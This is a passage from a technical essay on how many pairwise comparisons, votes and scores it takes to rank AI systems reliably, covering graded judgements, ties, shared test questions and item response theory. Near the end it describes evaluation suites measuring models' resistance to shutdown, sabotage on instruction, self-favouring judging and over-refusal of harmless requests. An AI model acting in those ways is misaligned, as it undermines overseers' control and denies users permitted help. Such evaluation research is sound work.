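One common rule picks the systems with the most pairwise wins, which are called the Copeland set. Suppose seven systems stand in a circle and each beats the next three. Each has three wins, so all seven tie for first. Suppose the evaluator has compared every pair except A and B. If A wins the last comparison, the seven-way tie stands. If B wins, B has four wins and is the only winner. The evaluator therefore has to compare all 21 pairs.

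Dey proved that this rule and two others require all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons in the worst case. Four more rules need on the order of n² comparisons. One of these picks the top cycle, the smallest group of systems whose members all beat every system outside it. *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2026) proves that even quantum algorithms with a bounded chance of error need on the order of n² queries to find the Copeland set, so an evaluator who chooses pairs at random and accepts some chance of error still needs that many.

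Finding a system that beats all others takes far fewer comparisons. For n systems it takes 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2, where the brackets mean rounding down, so eight systems need 11. The first seven form a knockout tournament. Its winner has beaten three systems and must still be compared with the other four. If there were no cycles, the first seven comparisons would be enough. If the winner loses any of the last four, no system beats all the others.

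Dey also shows that the other rules need fewer comparisons if the evaluator knows before testing that the top cycle is no larger than some fixed size. The number of comparisons then grows as n log n. Top cycles may often be small in practice if only closely matched systems form cycles.

Each of Dey's comparisons takes many votes when the judge makes errors. For eight systems with an error rate of 0.4 on every pair, finding the majority preference for all 28 pairs takes about 2,200 votes on average if the evaluator stops collecting votes on a pair once one system has a clear lead. Merge insertion with the same kind of early stopping takes about 1,200, so assuming there are no cycles reduces the number of votes by almost half.

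### Separate rankings for different prompts

An evaluator can also report a separate ranking for each kind of prompt, which can take fewer votes. In the example with A and B, the guaranteed bound from the previous section gives 25 votes for arithmetic and 11 for medicine, each with an error probability of 0.7%. Deciding which system wins the mixed vote takes 432 votes, because the large leads in opposite directions nearly cancel.

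Such a saving depends on knowing where the order changes. If the systems keep the same order and the same gaps in every group of prompts, splitting the prompts only multiplies the number of votes needed. Confirming the order of the eight systems takes about 1,010 votes when each beats the next 60% of the time, so 30 separate rankings would take about 30,000. An evaluator who tries many ways of splitting the prompts will also find some reversals by chance.

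Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid separate samples by letting each model's strength change with measurable features of the prompt:

strength of model i = b_i + c_i · x

Here x is a feature such as prompt length, b_i is system i's strength when x is zero, and c_i is how much that strength changes with x. All votes contribute to the same estimate, but there are more numbers to estimate. Since only differences in strength matter, eight systems have seven free strengths, and each feature adds seven more numbers, so ten features bring the total to 77.

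Unusual prompts require the most extra votes. In a linear regression with one feature, the variance of a prediction is proportional to 1 + z², where z is the prompt's distance from the average in standard deviations. By this approximation, ranking systems on prompts two standard deviations longer than average takes five times as many votes as on prompts of average length. The formula assumes that strength changes linearly with prompt length, which is hard to check where long prompts are rare.

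Avelar Menendez and colleagues demonstrated the method on five older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-7b, from an Arena data set of about 55,000 votes. The estimated ranking changed with prompt length. For short prompts, the rank sets of the two models they examined most closely were narrow. The sets widened as prompts grew longer, and beyond a certain length the data no longer supported an order among several models.

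## Graded comparisons against binary comparisons

Most of the methods so far use binary comparisons. A graded comparison also records the margin by which the winner was better, and it takes no more model runs or judgements than a binary one. The margins should reduce the number of comparisons needed, but whether they do depends on what the judge means by them and how the evaluator adds them up. The counts below are numbers of comparisons, whether binary or graded.

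### Grades without errors

If every answer is correct and has one of r levels, ranking n systems takes at least log(n!)/log(r) comparisons, by the same counting argument as for binary answers. For eight systems, using five levels instead of two lowers the bound from 16 comparisons to 7, because the number of possible orders, 40,320, is more than 5⁶ = 15,625 but less than 5⁷ = 78,125.

The evaluator may not be able to reach this bound of seven comparisons, because almost every comparison would have to divide the remaining possible orders fairly evenly among the five levels. Whether that happens depends on how far apart the systems are, which the evaluator can't control. If all eight are close together, the judge will answer "slightly better" every time. The graded comparison then works like a binary one, and sorting again takes 16 comparisons. If the systems are so close that the judge calls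 every comparison a tie, no number of comparisons will reveal the order.

Ranking n systems takes at least n − 1 comparisons on any scale, even if the judge reports exact differences in strength. Six comparisons among eight systems leave at least two groups with no comparison between them. Adding the same amount to every strength in one group changes none of the answers, but it can move that group above or below the other. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) assumes for the same reason that a chain of comparisons connects all the items. On a scale with six levels, like the one in *CARE*, the counting bound for eight systems is six, but the evaluator still needs seven comparisons.

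With exact differences, seven comparisons are also enough. The evaluator compares every other system with H and sorts the results. A leads H by 2.84 and B leads H by 2.43, so A ranks above B even though they were never compared directly. Binary comparisons would show only that A and B both beat H, which doesn't determine which of them ranks higher.

### Averaging grades or counting winners

Suppose each of the judge's measurements of the difference between A and B is the true difference θ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. A graded comparison returns the measurement, and a binary comparison returns only its sign.

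The average of m grades is θ, give or take σ/√m. If the evaluator counts winners instead, A's chance of winning is about ½ + f(0)θ when θ is small, where f(0) is the height of the noise distribution at zero. A's wins minus its losses, divided by m, then come to 2f(0)θ on average, give or take 1/√m. Setting the two ratios of signal to noise equal shows that counting winners takes

1 / (4 f(0)² σ²)

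times as many comparisons as averaging grades.

For normally distributed noise, f(0) is 1/(σ√(2π)), and the factor is π/2, or about 1.57. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, f(0) is 1/(σ√2), and the factor is one half, so counting winners needs half as many comparisons as averaging grades. Duchi (2021) derives both results from the same slopes in *Asymptotic testing*, a set of Stanford lecture slides.

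The table applies this to one pair of neighbours in the running example, with the same 0.7% error probability per pair as before.

| Better system wins | Counting winners | Averaging grades, normal noise | Averaging grades, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 144 | 94 | 241 |
| 55% | 594 | 380 | 1,080 |
| 52% | 3,746 | 2,390 | 7,200 |
| 51% | 15,000 | 9,550 | 29,400 |

Both factors are exact only as the gaps approach zero. At a 60% win rate, averaging under Laplace noise takes 1.7 times as many comparisons as counting winners, not twice as many.

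Averaging does badly with heavy tails because the judge occasionally reports a huge difference in the wrong direction. One such grade can cancel many ordinary ones in an average, but it adds only one loss to a count of winners. The best rule for Laplace noise caps the size of each grade at θ. For nearly equal systems, this is almost the same as counting winners.

Real scales have only a few levels, but that is enough to get most of the benefit. The next table assumes normally distributed noise, the 60% win rate of A against B, and boundaries between levels that are close to their best positions.

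| What the judge reports | Comparisons of A with B |
|---|---|
| Winner only | 144 |
| Winner or tie | 114 |
| Five levels, scored −2 to 2 | 101 |
| Exact measured difference | 94 |

Medical statisticians have found savings of similar size in real data. Trial researchers often record recovery on a scale with several levels, then reduce it to "good" or "bad" for the analysis. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* cites a calculation by Armstrong and Sloan in which this reduction raised the variance of the estimated effect by 25% to 50%. The normal model predicts an increase of at most 57% for small effects. *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome* found that comparisons of hospitals treating stroke and brain injury needed considerably fewer patients when they used the full scale, and cites earlier trials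 in which the saving reached 40%. Doctors designed these scales so that each level describes a visibly different state of health, whereas a judge who calls one chatbot's reply "much better" than another's may not be applying any such standard.

### Margins that carry no information

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, study a judge whose margins are pure noise, and prove that binary comparisons then give better rankings than graded ones under a simple counting rule. In their model, the result k of comparing two systems is a whole number from −K to K, excluding zero. Its sign shows the winner and its size is the margin. If γ is the difference in strength, then

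P(k) ∝ exp(φ(γ) + ψ(k)) when the first system wins

P(k) ∝ exp(−φ(γ) + ψ(k)) when the second system wins

The function φ increases with the difference in strength and determines how often the stronger system wins. Choosing φ(γ) = γ/2 gives the Bradley–Terry model. The function ψ depends only on the size of the margin and determines how common each margin is.

Once the winner is known, the term with φ is the same for every margin and cancels. The probability of margin k is then e^ψ(k) divided by the sum of these terms over all margins, which does not depend on γ. The judge is therefore as likely to call A "much better" when it beats the closely matched B as when it beats the much weaker H. The margins follow the same distribution when H beats A.

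The counting rule adds up each system's margins, positive and negative, and ranks systems by their totals. Since the margins are unrelated to the true difference, they multiply each win or loss by a random number. For closely matched systems, this raises the number of comparisons needed by a factor of

1 + 1/SNR

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the square of the average margin divided by the variance of the margins. If margins of 1 to 5 are equally likely, their mean is 3 and their variance is 2, so the SNR is 4.5 and the factor is 1.22. The evaluator needs 22% more comparisons than by counting winners. For A and B the penalty is slightly larger, because their gap is not negligible, and the number rises from 144 to 177.

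The factor depends on the scale. Xu and colleagues prove that with K margins the SNR is at least 4K/(K + 1)². A scale with only "slightly better" and "much better", scored 1 and 2, therefore adds at most 12.5% to the number of comparisons. With five margins the increase can reach 80%, but only if the judge uses only the smallest and largest margins. If larger margins are never more common than smaller ones, the increase with five margins is at most 56%.

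Another of their theorems shows that, as the number of comparisons grows, the probability of getting the order wrong by counting winners becomes negligible relative to the probability of getting it wrong by summing grades. This is consistent with a penalty of only 22%. After 144 comparisons of A with B, counting winners gets the order wrong 0.7% of the time and summing grades about 1.4%. After 576 comparisons, summing grades is wrong roughly ten times as often as counting winners, but both probabilities are far below one in 10,000.

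In every simulated setting with 10, 20 or 40 systems, counting winners misranked fewer pairs on average than summing grades. With only two systems and few comparisons, summing grades sometimes did better, probably because the analysis counts a draw as a failure. Fifty binary comparisons between nearly equal systems end in a 25–25 draw about 11% of the time, whereas summing grades rarely produces a draw. If the evaluator breaks draws with a coin toss, counting winners is never worse under this model, even with few comparisons.

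### Why keeping the grade never hurts an optimal method

The result is consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that no processing of data can add information about its source. Turning graded comparisons into binary ones therefore cannot make the data more informative. But the inequality concerns the best possible use of the data, and adding up margins is not the best use when the margins are noise. An optimal method given the same grades would discard the margins and count winners. The loss comes from adding up the margins, and Xu and colleagues limit their claim to that rule.

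Suppose that, in the running example, the judge calls A "much better" when B abandons its answer and A does not, and "slightly better" when both do the same thing but A hedges less. The example has assumed that A wins 60% of the time both on the 10% of questions that separate the two systems and on the rest, so the margin gives no information about which system is better, as in the model above. If finer signs such as hedging did not indicate which system is better, the margin would be very informative.

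Three ways of using the same verdicts lead to very different numbers of comparisons:

| Rule | Finer signs favour A 60% of the time | Finer signs are random |
|---|---|---|
| Count every win equally | 144 | 15,000 |
| Score slight wins 1 and large wins 3 | 180 | 3,000 |
| Count only large wins | 1,430 | 1,430 |

Scoring large wins three times as heavily as small ones requires 25% more comparisons in one case and 80% fewer in the other. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies might therefore choose this scoring to limit the risk of needing far more comparisons.

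It is better to estimate the weights. If a share s of the verdicts at a certain margin favours the better system, the best weight for that margin is ln(s/(1 − s)). When all margins have the same share, they get equal weights and the rule reduces to counting winners. When slight wins are random, s is one half and their weight is zero. Under normal noise with five levels, "much better" gets about 2.25 times the weight of "slightly better". Estimating the weights from a small sample introduces errors, so the guarantee that grades never hurt applies fully only when the evaluator knows how the margins arise.

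### Checks on real margins

The evaluator can use the same shares to test whether a judge's margins are informative. Half of the data is used to decide which system in each pair is better, and the other half to count how often the verdicts at each margin match that decision. If the margins are noise, "much better" verdicts are right no more often than "slightly better" ones. With normally distributed noise and five levels, "much better" verdicts would favour A over B 71% of the time and "slightly better" verdicts 60%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 900 comparisons of pairs as close as A and B, nearly as many as confirming the whole order. Running the test on verdicts from earlier studies with the same judge, or on pairs that are further apart, makes more sense.

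A second check is whether the judge reports larger margins when the stronger system wins than when the weaker one does, as it should if margins reflect the measured difference. Under normal noise, the average margin would be about four times as large when A beats H as when H beats A. In Xu and colleagues' model, the two averages would be equal.

Xu and colleagues do not report either check. They motivate their model by showing that large margins are rarer than small ones in three data sets: point differences in the 2023–24 NBA season, differences between MovieLens users' film ratings, and differences between GPT-4's ratings of language models' answers. This pattern is compatible with their model, but it would also appear if margins were accurate and most pairs were closely matched.

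They also tested the two rules on MovieLens. For each pair of popular films, they applied each rule to 70% of the comparisons to decide which film people preferred, then predicted the winner of each remaining comparison. Over 100 random splits, counting winners predicted better than summing rating differences, by a highly significant margin. However, the test's design favours counting winners because it measures only how well each rule predicts the winners of single comparisons. When viewers disagree, the film that wins most comparisons can have the lower average rating, as in the example with arithmetic and medicine. Counting winners can therefore do better even when every rating is accurate.

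Cohere's finding that its finer preference scale did not change the order of its models is also weak evidence. With enough comparisons, grades would usually give the same order as counting winners, whether or not the grades were informative.

### When asking for a number makes the judge less accurate

All of this assumes that the judge would choose the same winner whether or not the evaluator asks for a grade. Shah and colleagues found that people's answers can change with the form of the question. In each of seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, they randomly assigned 100 participants to one of two versions of a task. Some participants gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph, while the others saw two items at a time and chose the one with the larger number.

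To compare the versions, Shah and colleagues converted the numbers into winners, counting equal numbers as half an error. Five tasks had known answers. The slogan and search-result tasks did not, so their "error" is how often participants disagreed with one another.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising slogans | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
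| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in every task, although the differences for slogans and ages were small. The times are for whole tasks, and each pair of items needed two numbers but only one comparison, so part of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers.

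The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the comparisons came from different participants answering a different question and were not computed from the numbers. Shah and colleagues suggest that people compare two items without first estimating a number for each.

A less noisy answer can still contain less information, so for the three tasks whose data allowed it, they also combined the answers of five randomly chosen participants from each version and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons had the higher correlation with the true order in all three tasks, at 0.55 against 0.09 for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for notes and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling, though the spelling result varied so much between repetitions that it means little. When they measured how close the estimated numbers were to the true ones, comparisons were better for distances and notes, and numerical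 answers were very slightly better for spelling.

Shah and colleagues explain why neither form is always better. For both, the squared error per item is proportional to dσ²/n for d items and n answers, where σ is the noise of that kind of answer. Which form is better therefore depends on the two noise levels, not on the number of answers. But the theory doesn't give the noise levels at which one form becomes better than the other, because the upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. They recommend a small trial of both forms on items whose true values are known.

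The participants who gave numbers rated each item separately, so the experiments don't show what happens when a judge compares two systems and also grades the difference. With normal noise, grading on a five-level scale reduces the number of comparisons needed to order A and B from 144 to 101. But if asking for the grade made the judge less careful, so that A came out ahead in 58% of comparisons instead of 60%, this reduction would disappear. An evaluator can test for this by asking for grades in a random half of the comparisons and checking whether the judge picks the right winner as often as in the other half.

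### Ties as a third answer

The simplest graded comparison lets the judge call a tie instead of picking a winner. Without errors, allowing three answers lowers the counting bound for eight systems from 16 to 10, but a tie between two systems that differ doesn't show which is better. With normal noise, allowing ties reduced the number of comparisons of A with B from 144 to 114. When the judge sees almost no difference, a forced choice is little better than a coin toss, and a tie keeps that near-random verdict out of the count.

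The saving is largest when the judge calls a tie in about 45% of comparisons between systems as close as A and B. This fits a more general result. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* notes that when researchers divide normally distributed data into groups, larger groups in the middle are more efficient than groups of equal size.

How an evaluator should count ties depends on what causes them. Many rating systems treat a tie as evidence that two systems are equally good and move their ratings closer together. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, the stronger player loses points after a tie. If A beats H 94% of the time, a single tie with H loses A about as many points as it gains from eight wins. This penalty would be unfair if the question was so easy that any system would have held its answer.

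Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this interpretation on three sets of Arena votes, with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons. Between 30% and 40% were ties. For each of four rating systems, they went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They ran each system twice, once updating after every vote and once skipping the updates after ties, and predicted the ties in both runs.

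Skipping these updates improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of data set and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On one data set, for example, the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry ratings rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't come from using less data.

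Ties depended more on the question than on the systems being compared. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Ties were rarer, by 4% to 11%, only in the 10% of comparisons with the largest rating differences.

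An evaluator can ignore ties when ordering a single pair without losing information, provided the judge is as likely to call a tie when A is better as when B is better by the same amount. Ties could still help to order other pairs if they measured closeness. For example, if B and C both rank below A, and A ties more often with B than with C, then B is probably better than C. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest that ties are a very weak signal of closeness in Arena's votes.

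A judge can also call too many ties. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), twelve language models compared pairs of arguments, and the share of ties varied greatly with the model and the prompt. Mistral-7B called a tie in up to 92% of comparisons when it had to reason step by step, while larger models called fewer. With a judge that tied this often, an evaluator comparing A with B would need about 265 comparisons if the judge named a winner only when the measured difference was very large, and about 1,800 if its ties were unrelated to the size of the difference. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced ties, but the models then tended to favour one of the two arguments more strongly.

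## Scoring each system separately on shared test items

An evaluator can also rank systems without comparing them directly, by grading each one on a common scale and sorting the average grades. The counts below are numbers of individual scores. If a single score showed a system's exact level of the property, on a scale with at least eight values, eight scores would rank eight systems. That is half the sixteen binary comparisons that sorting them takes. A score that records only whether a system held its answer has just two possible values, so one score per system could not separate all eight, even if every score were correct.

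### How many scores each system needs

Real scores vary from one conversation to the next. Suppose the evaluator runs m conversations with D and m with E, on different questions, and averages the scores. If single scores have variances s_D² and s_E², the averages have variances s_D²/m and s_E²/m, and the variance of their difference is the sum of the two. To get the order right with a given probability, the true difference d has to be z standard errors:

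d = z · √((s_D² + s_E²)/m), so m = z² (s_D² + s_E²)/d²

For the 0.7% error probability per pair used earlier, z is 2.45 and z² is 6.

In the running example, a conversation scores 1 if the system abandons its answer and 0 if it doesn't. The score's variance is r(1 − r), where r is the abandonment rate. D's rate of 13.0% gives a variance of 0.113, and E's rate of 18.4% gives 0.150. The variances sum to 0.263 and the rates differ by 0.054, so m = 6 × 0.263/0.054², or about 540 conversations with each system.

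| Pair | Difference in rates | Scores per system |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 points | 1,500 |
| B and C | 2.8 points | 1,085 |
| C and D | 3.9 points | 770 |
| D and E | 5.4 points | 540 |
| E and F | 6.8 points | 440 |
| F and G | 8.4 points | 350 |
| G and H | 9.6 points | 305 |

The evaluator can use B's scores twice, once against A and once against C. Ranking all eight systems therefore takes 1,500 scores each for A and B, 1,085 for C and so on down to 305 for H, or about 6,500 in total. An evaluator who doesn't know the rates in advance and runs 1,500 conversations with every system needs 12,000 in total.

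Confirming the same order took about 1,010 binary comparisons, or 2,020 runs, but only because the judge also noticed hedging and half-apologies. Without those signs, ranking A and B alone took about 1,430 questions, nearly as many as the 1,500 here. The number of tests needed depends more on how much of the behaviour the result records than on whether the judge sees one conversation or two.

### Why the same questions help

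If D and E face different questions, E may look worse only because it drew harder ones. When both face the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, and most of its effect cancels in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the average difference over n shared questions as

(Var(s_D) + Var(s_E) − 2 Cov(x_D, x_E))/n

Here s is a system's score on a question and x is its expected score on that question, averaged over many runs. The covariance is positive if the two systems tend to fail on the same questions.

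In the running example so far, each system's abandonment rate is the same on every question, so the covariance is zero. Suppose instead that a fifth of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. D abandons its answer on 49% of these and E on 68%, while on the other questions the rates are 4% and 6%. The overall rates are still 13.0% and 18.4%. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.62, or 0.045, so the variance per question falls from 0.263 to 0.174. About 360 shared questions then rank D and E as reliably as 540 separate ones.

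The saving in practice may be larger. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's own score. For two similar models, that is about half the unpaired variance, so sharing questions roughly halves the number needed. But Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, and the saving may differ for a behaviour like sycophancy. The evaluator also needs each system's result on each question, because published averages allow only the unpaired calculation.

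### New questions or repeated runs

Repeated runs of a question average out only the variation between runs. With K runs per question, the number of questions is

n = z² (ω² + (v_D + v_E)/K)/d²

where ω² is the variance across questions of the difference in expected scores, and v_D and v_E are the average variances between runs on one question. This is Miller's formula with a different multiplier. Miller uses 7.85 instead of 6, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

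For D and E with the tempting questions, ω² is 0.005 and v_D + v_E is 0.169. Running each question ten times cuts the number of questions from about 360 to 44, but raises the number of conversations with each system from about 360 to 440. Running each question once is therefore more efficient when questions are plentiful. Repeats make sense when questions are scarce, as on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. According to Wang, if each model answers each problem once and the analysis is unpaired, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

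Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example should give 727, because it assumes that two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, which halves the variance of the difference, but Miller reduces it by only a third.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, as if the test had only about a ninth as many questions. In the running example, ten rewordings of one arithmetic problem would have the same weakness.

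Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, does not replace repeated runs. A system that gives in on 60% of its replies to a question may give in every time at temperature zero. The variation between runs then becomes variation between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour being tested.

### Item response theory

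Some questions separate systems much better than others. If all eight systems hold their answer, the question contributes nothing to the ranking. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from psychological testing, describes this with two numbers per question:

P(system i holds on question j) = 1/(1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

System i has strength θ_i, question j has difficulty b_j, and the discrimination a_j determines how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If a_j is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the question as the opponent.

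Fisher information measures how much one result adds to what the evaluator knows about a system's strength. In this model it is

I = a² · P(1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated strength is approximately one divided by the square root of the total information from the questions. A question is most informative when the system is equally likely to hold or give in, and doubling its discrimination makes it as informative as four such questions.

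The formula shows why it took so many tests to separate A and B. A holds its answer 95.7% of the time, so a typical question with a discrimination of 1 gives 0.041 units of information, out of a maximum of 0.25. With questions hard enough that A and B each give in about half the time, the evaluator could separate them with about 290 conversations per system instead of 1,500. But this works only if one scale describes all the questions, so that the system that does better on the easy ones also does better on the hard ones.

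One scale doesn't seem to be enough to measure AI safety as a whole. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted an item response model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the language models' abilities and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. Language models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones, so those that scored higher on one benchmark tended to score lower on another. An evaluator who picked the most discriminating questions from all eight benchmarks could end up ranking systems mainly by how often they refuse.

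A question's discrimination is also hard to estimate from a small number of models. If a question happens to divide the observed models perfectly, its estimated discrimination goes to infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, chose the 25 most discriminating questions using one half, and re-estimated the discrimination of those questions using the other. On two benchmarks, the questions kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that make extreme estimates less extreme raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

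Even so, a small, selected subset of a benchmark's questions can reproduce its overall ranking. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, choosing questions adaptively for each model. Where the method could reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, it needed at least 80% fewer questions. Fixed subsets, which give every model the same questions, needed 80% to 99.8% fewer.

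A rank correlation of 0.90 is a fairly easy target, however. A ranking that swapped A with B, C with D, E with F and G with H would still have a correlation of 0.905 with the true order, although it would get four of the seven neighbouring pairs wrong. Wang is also sceptical of item response theory in general, because a few questions cannot give a reliable result when a model's answers vary a lot between runs.

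### Adaptive tests with continuous scores

Item response theory usually deals with right-or-wrong answers, whereas a judge may grade a reply anywhere between 0 and 1. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend the model to such grades. The expected score μ follows the same curve as before, with a discrimination of 1, and the variance of a score is

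k · μ(1 − μ)

The noise parameter k measures how noisy a continuous score is relative to a right-or-wrong one, with k = 1 meaning equally noisy. The information in one continuous score is about μ(1 − μ)/k, so at k = 0.1 it gives as much information as ten right-or-wrong answers from a system of the same strength. Ranking the systems can still take more than a tenth as many tests, because their scores can be much closer together on the continuous scale. On one measure in the study, all the models' average scores were within 0.7% of each other.

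The evaluator first runs a set of calibration models on every question. Their average score on each question gives its difficulty, and the spread around the predicted scores gives a single k for the whole test. For a new system, the algorithm repeatedly picks the question that is most informative at the current estimate of the system's strength. Since k is the same for every question, this is the question whose expected score is closest to 0.5.

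Several systems share one budget. The algorithm sets aside those whose order relative to their neighbours is already clear, and among the rest it tests the one with the highest value of

SE²/((n + 1) · c)

Here SE is the standard error of the system's strength, n is the number of tests it has had and c is the cost of one more. Another test lowers the squared standard error by roughly SE²/(n + 1), so following the rule gives the largest reduction per dollar. If D costs four times as much per test as E, E gets about twice as many tests. This costs about 10% less than testing both equally to measure the difference between them with the same precision.

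Balkır and colleagues tried the method on five data sets, covering summaries, translation, open questions and the detection of personal information. Some data sets had several scoring methods, which made nine combinations of data set and scoring method. They used 21 models, repeatedly setting four aside and ranking those four with a budget equivalent to 20 questions per model. They measured success by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, taking the ranking on the full data set as correct.

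| Method | Average τ | Average τ, unseen model families |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Fixed subset | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Random questions | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The adaptive method used about 2% of the questions. Its advantage of 0.13 over random questions equals about 0.4 of a pair, out of the six pairs that four models form. Orders to which it assigned at least 95% confidence were right 99% of the time, but this covers only about half of the pairs, because the method reported the other 51% as ties. The full data left only 26% tied.

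A fixed subset of questions did nearly as well as the adaptive method. Balkır and colleagues chose the questions that best separated the calibration models and gave them to every new model, using the same amount of testing as the adaptive method. The two methods each came first on four of the nine combinations, and random questions came first on the remaining one. On translation scored with BLEU, the fixed subset reached 0.93 and the adaptive method 0.76.

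The adaptive method did better than the fixed subset when the new models came from companies whose models were not used in the calibration. The fixed subset ranked these new models perfectly on five combinations but put them in roughly reverse order on both measures of truthfulness. This is weak evidence that adaptive testing works better on unfamiliar systems, because the test used only three new models, which form three pairs. Four of the five authors did the work at Trismik, which publishes the method's code, or have a post there, so a replication by others would be useful.

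The 2% figure also leaves out calibration. Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models on every question at four temperature settings, which amounts to 68 full evaluations, so the method saves work only after about 70 evaluations of new models. An evaluator with eight systems and a new set of questions would do better to run all eight in full. Using one temperature instead of four would lower the threshold to about 17, still more than eight. The calculation also compares the method with full evaluation, although random questions take no more work to run than adaptive ones and need no calibration.

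### Random subsets

Choosing questions at random compares better with other selection methods as the test gets longer. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that no method of picking very small subsets reliably ordered models less than four accuracy points apart. With 500 questions, many methods agreed with the full benchmark on such pairs more than 90% of the time, and random selection was competitive with the others. These results fit the formula for shared questions. With Wang's rule for the variance, the formula gives a standard error of about 11 points on the difference between two models near 60% accuracy with 20 questions, and about 2 points with 500.

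*HoloCosm* (2026) points out that random subsets are good on average but vary considerably from draw to draw, and an evaluator usually draws only one and reuses it for every model. Choosing questions by their text alone doesn't solve this, since methods that did so in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) often estimated the full scores much less accurately than random subsets of the same size. The evaluator seems to need some results from real models to beat random selection.

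### A suite for behavioural tendencies

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks with fixed questions, but many behaviours show only in longer conversations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that generates tests for these behaviours. The evaluator describes a behaviour, and language models then invent scenarios, simulate the user and any software tools, and grade each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the system showed the behaviour.

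The published results cover 16 models and four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage on instruction, resisting shutdown, and favouring oneself when acting as a neutral judge. For each model and behaviour, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues generated three suites of 100 conversations, 19,200 in all. Claude Opus 4.1 ran and graded the conversations. The researchers report the share graded 7 or higher and the standard deviation across the three suites.

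These numbers are enough to find large differences. Suppose two models show a behaviour in about 30% of conversations. With 300 independent conversations each, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, so the true rates must differ by about 9 points to keep the probability of ranking the models in the wrong order to the 0.7% used here. Models closer than that belong in the same tier. In a separate check, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours and compared them with the same models without instructions. Suites of 50 conversations distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours, but these differences are probably much larger than those between neighbours in a ranking of 16 models.

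*Bloom* doesn't necessarily test every system on the same scenarios, because it can generate different ones each time and its simulated user reacts to what the system writes. When the scenarios differ, the evaluator loses the advantage of shared questions. *Bloom* also supports fixed single-turn tests, which restore that advantage but can't show how a system behaves as a conversation develops.

The tool's settings also affect the ranking. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues ranked four Claude models by self-preference under different settings and measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased under nearly all settings, while the other three changed places. Running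 more conversations under one setting would not have revealed this or corrected a consistent error by the single judge.

### Turning grades into a rate

Counting the conversations with a grade of 7 or more treats a 1 like a 6 and a 7 like a 10. *Bloom* doesn't measure what this loses, but a short calculation gives an idea. Suppose grades are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a share q of them is above the threshold, and f is the height of the distribution there. If two systems differ slightly in their average, the same reasoning as for counting winners instead of averaging graded comparisons shows that counting conversations above the threshold takes

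q(1 − q)/(f² σ²)

times as many conversations as averaging the grades.

| Share above the threshold | Conversations needed, relative to averaging |
|---|---|
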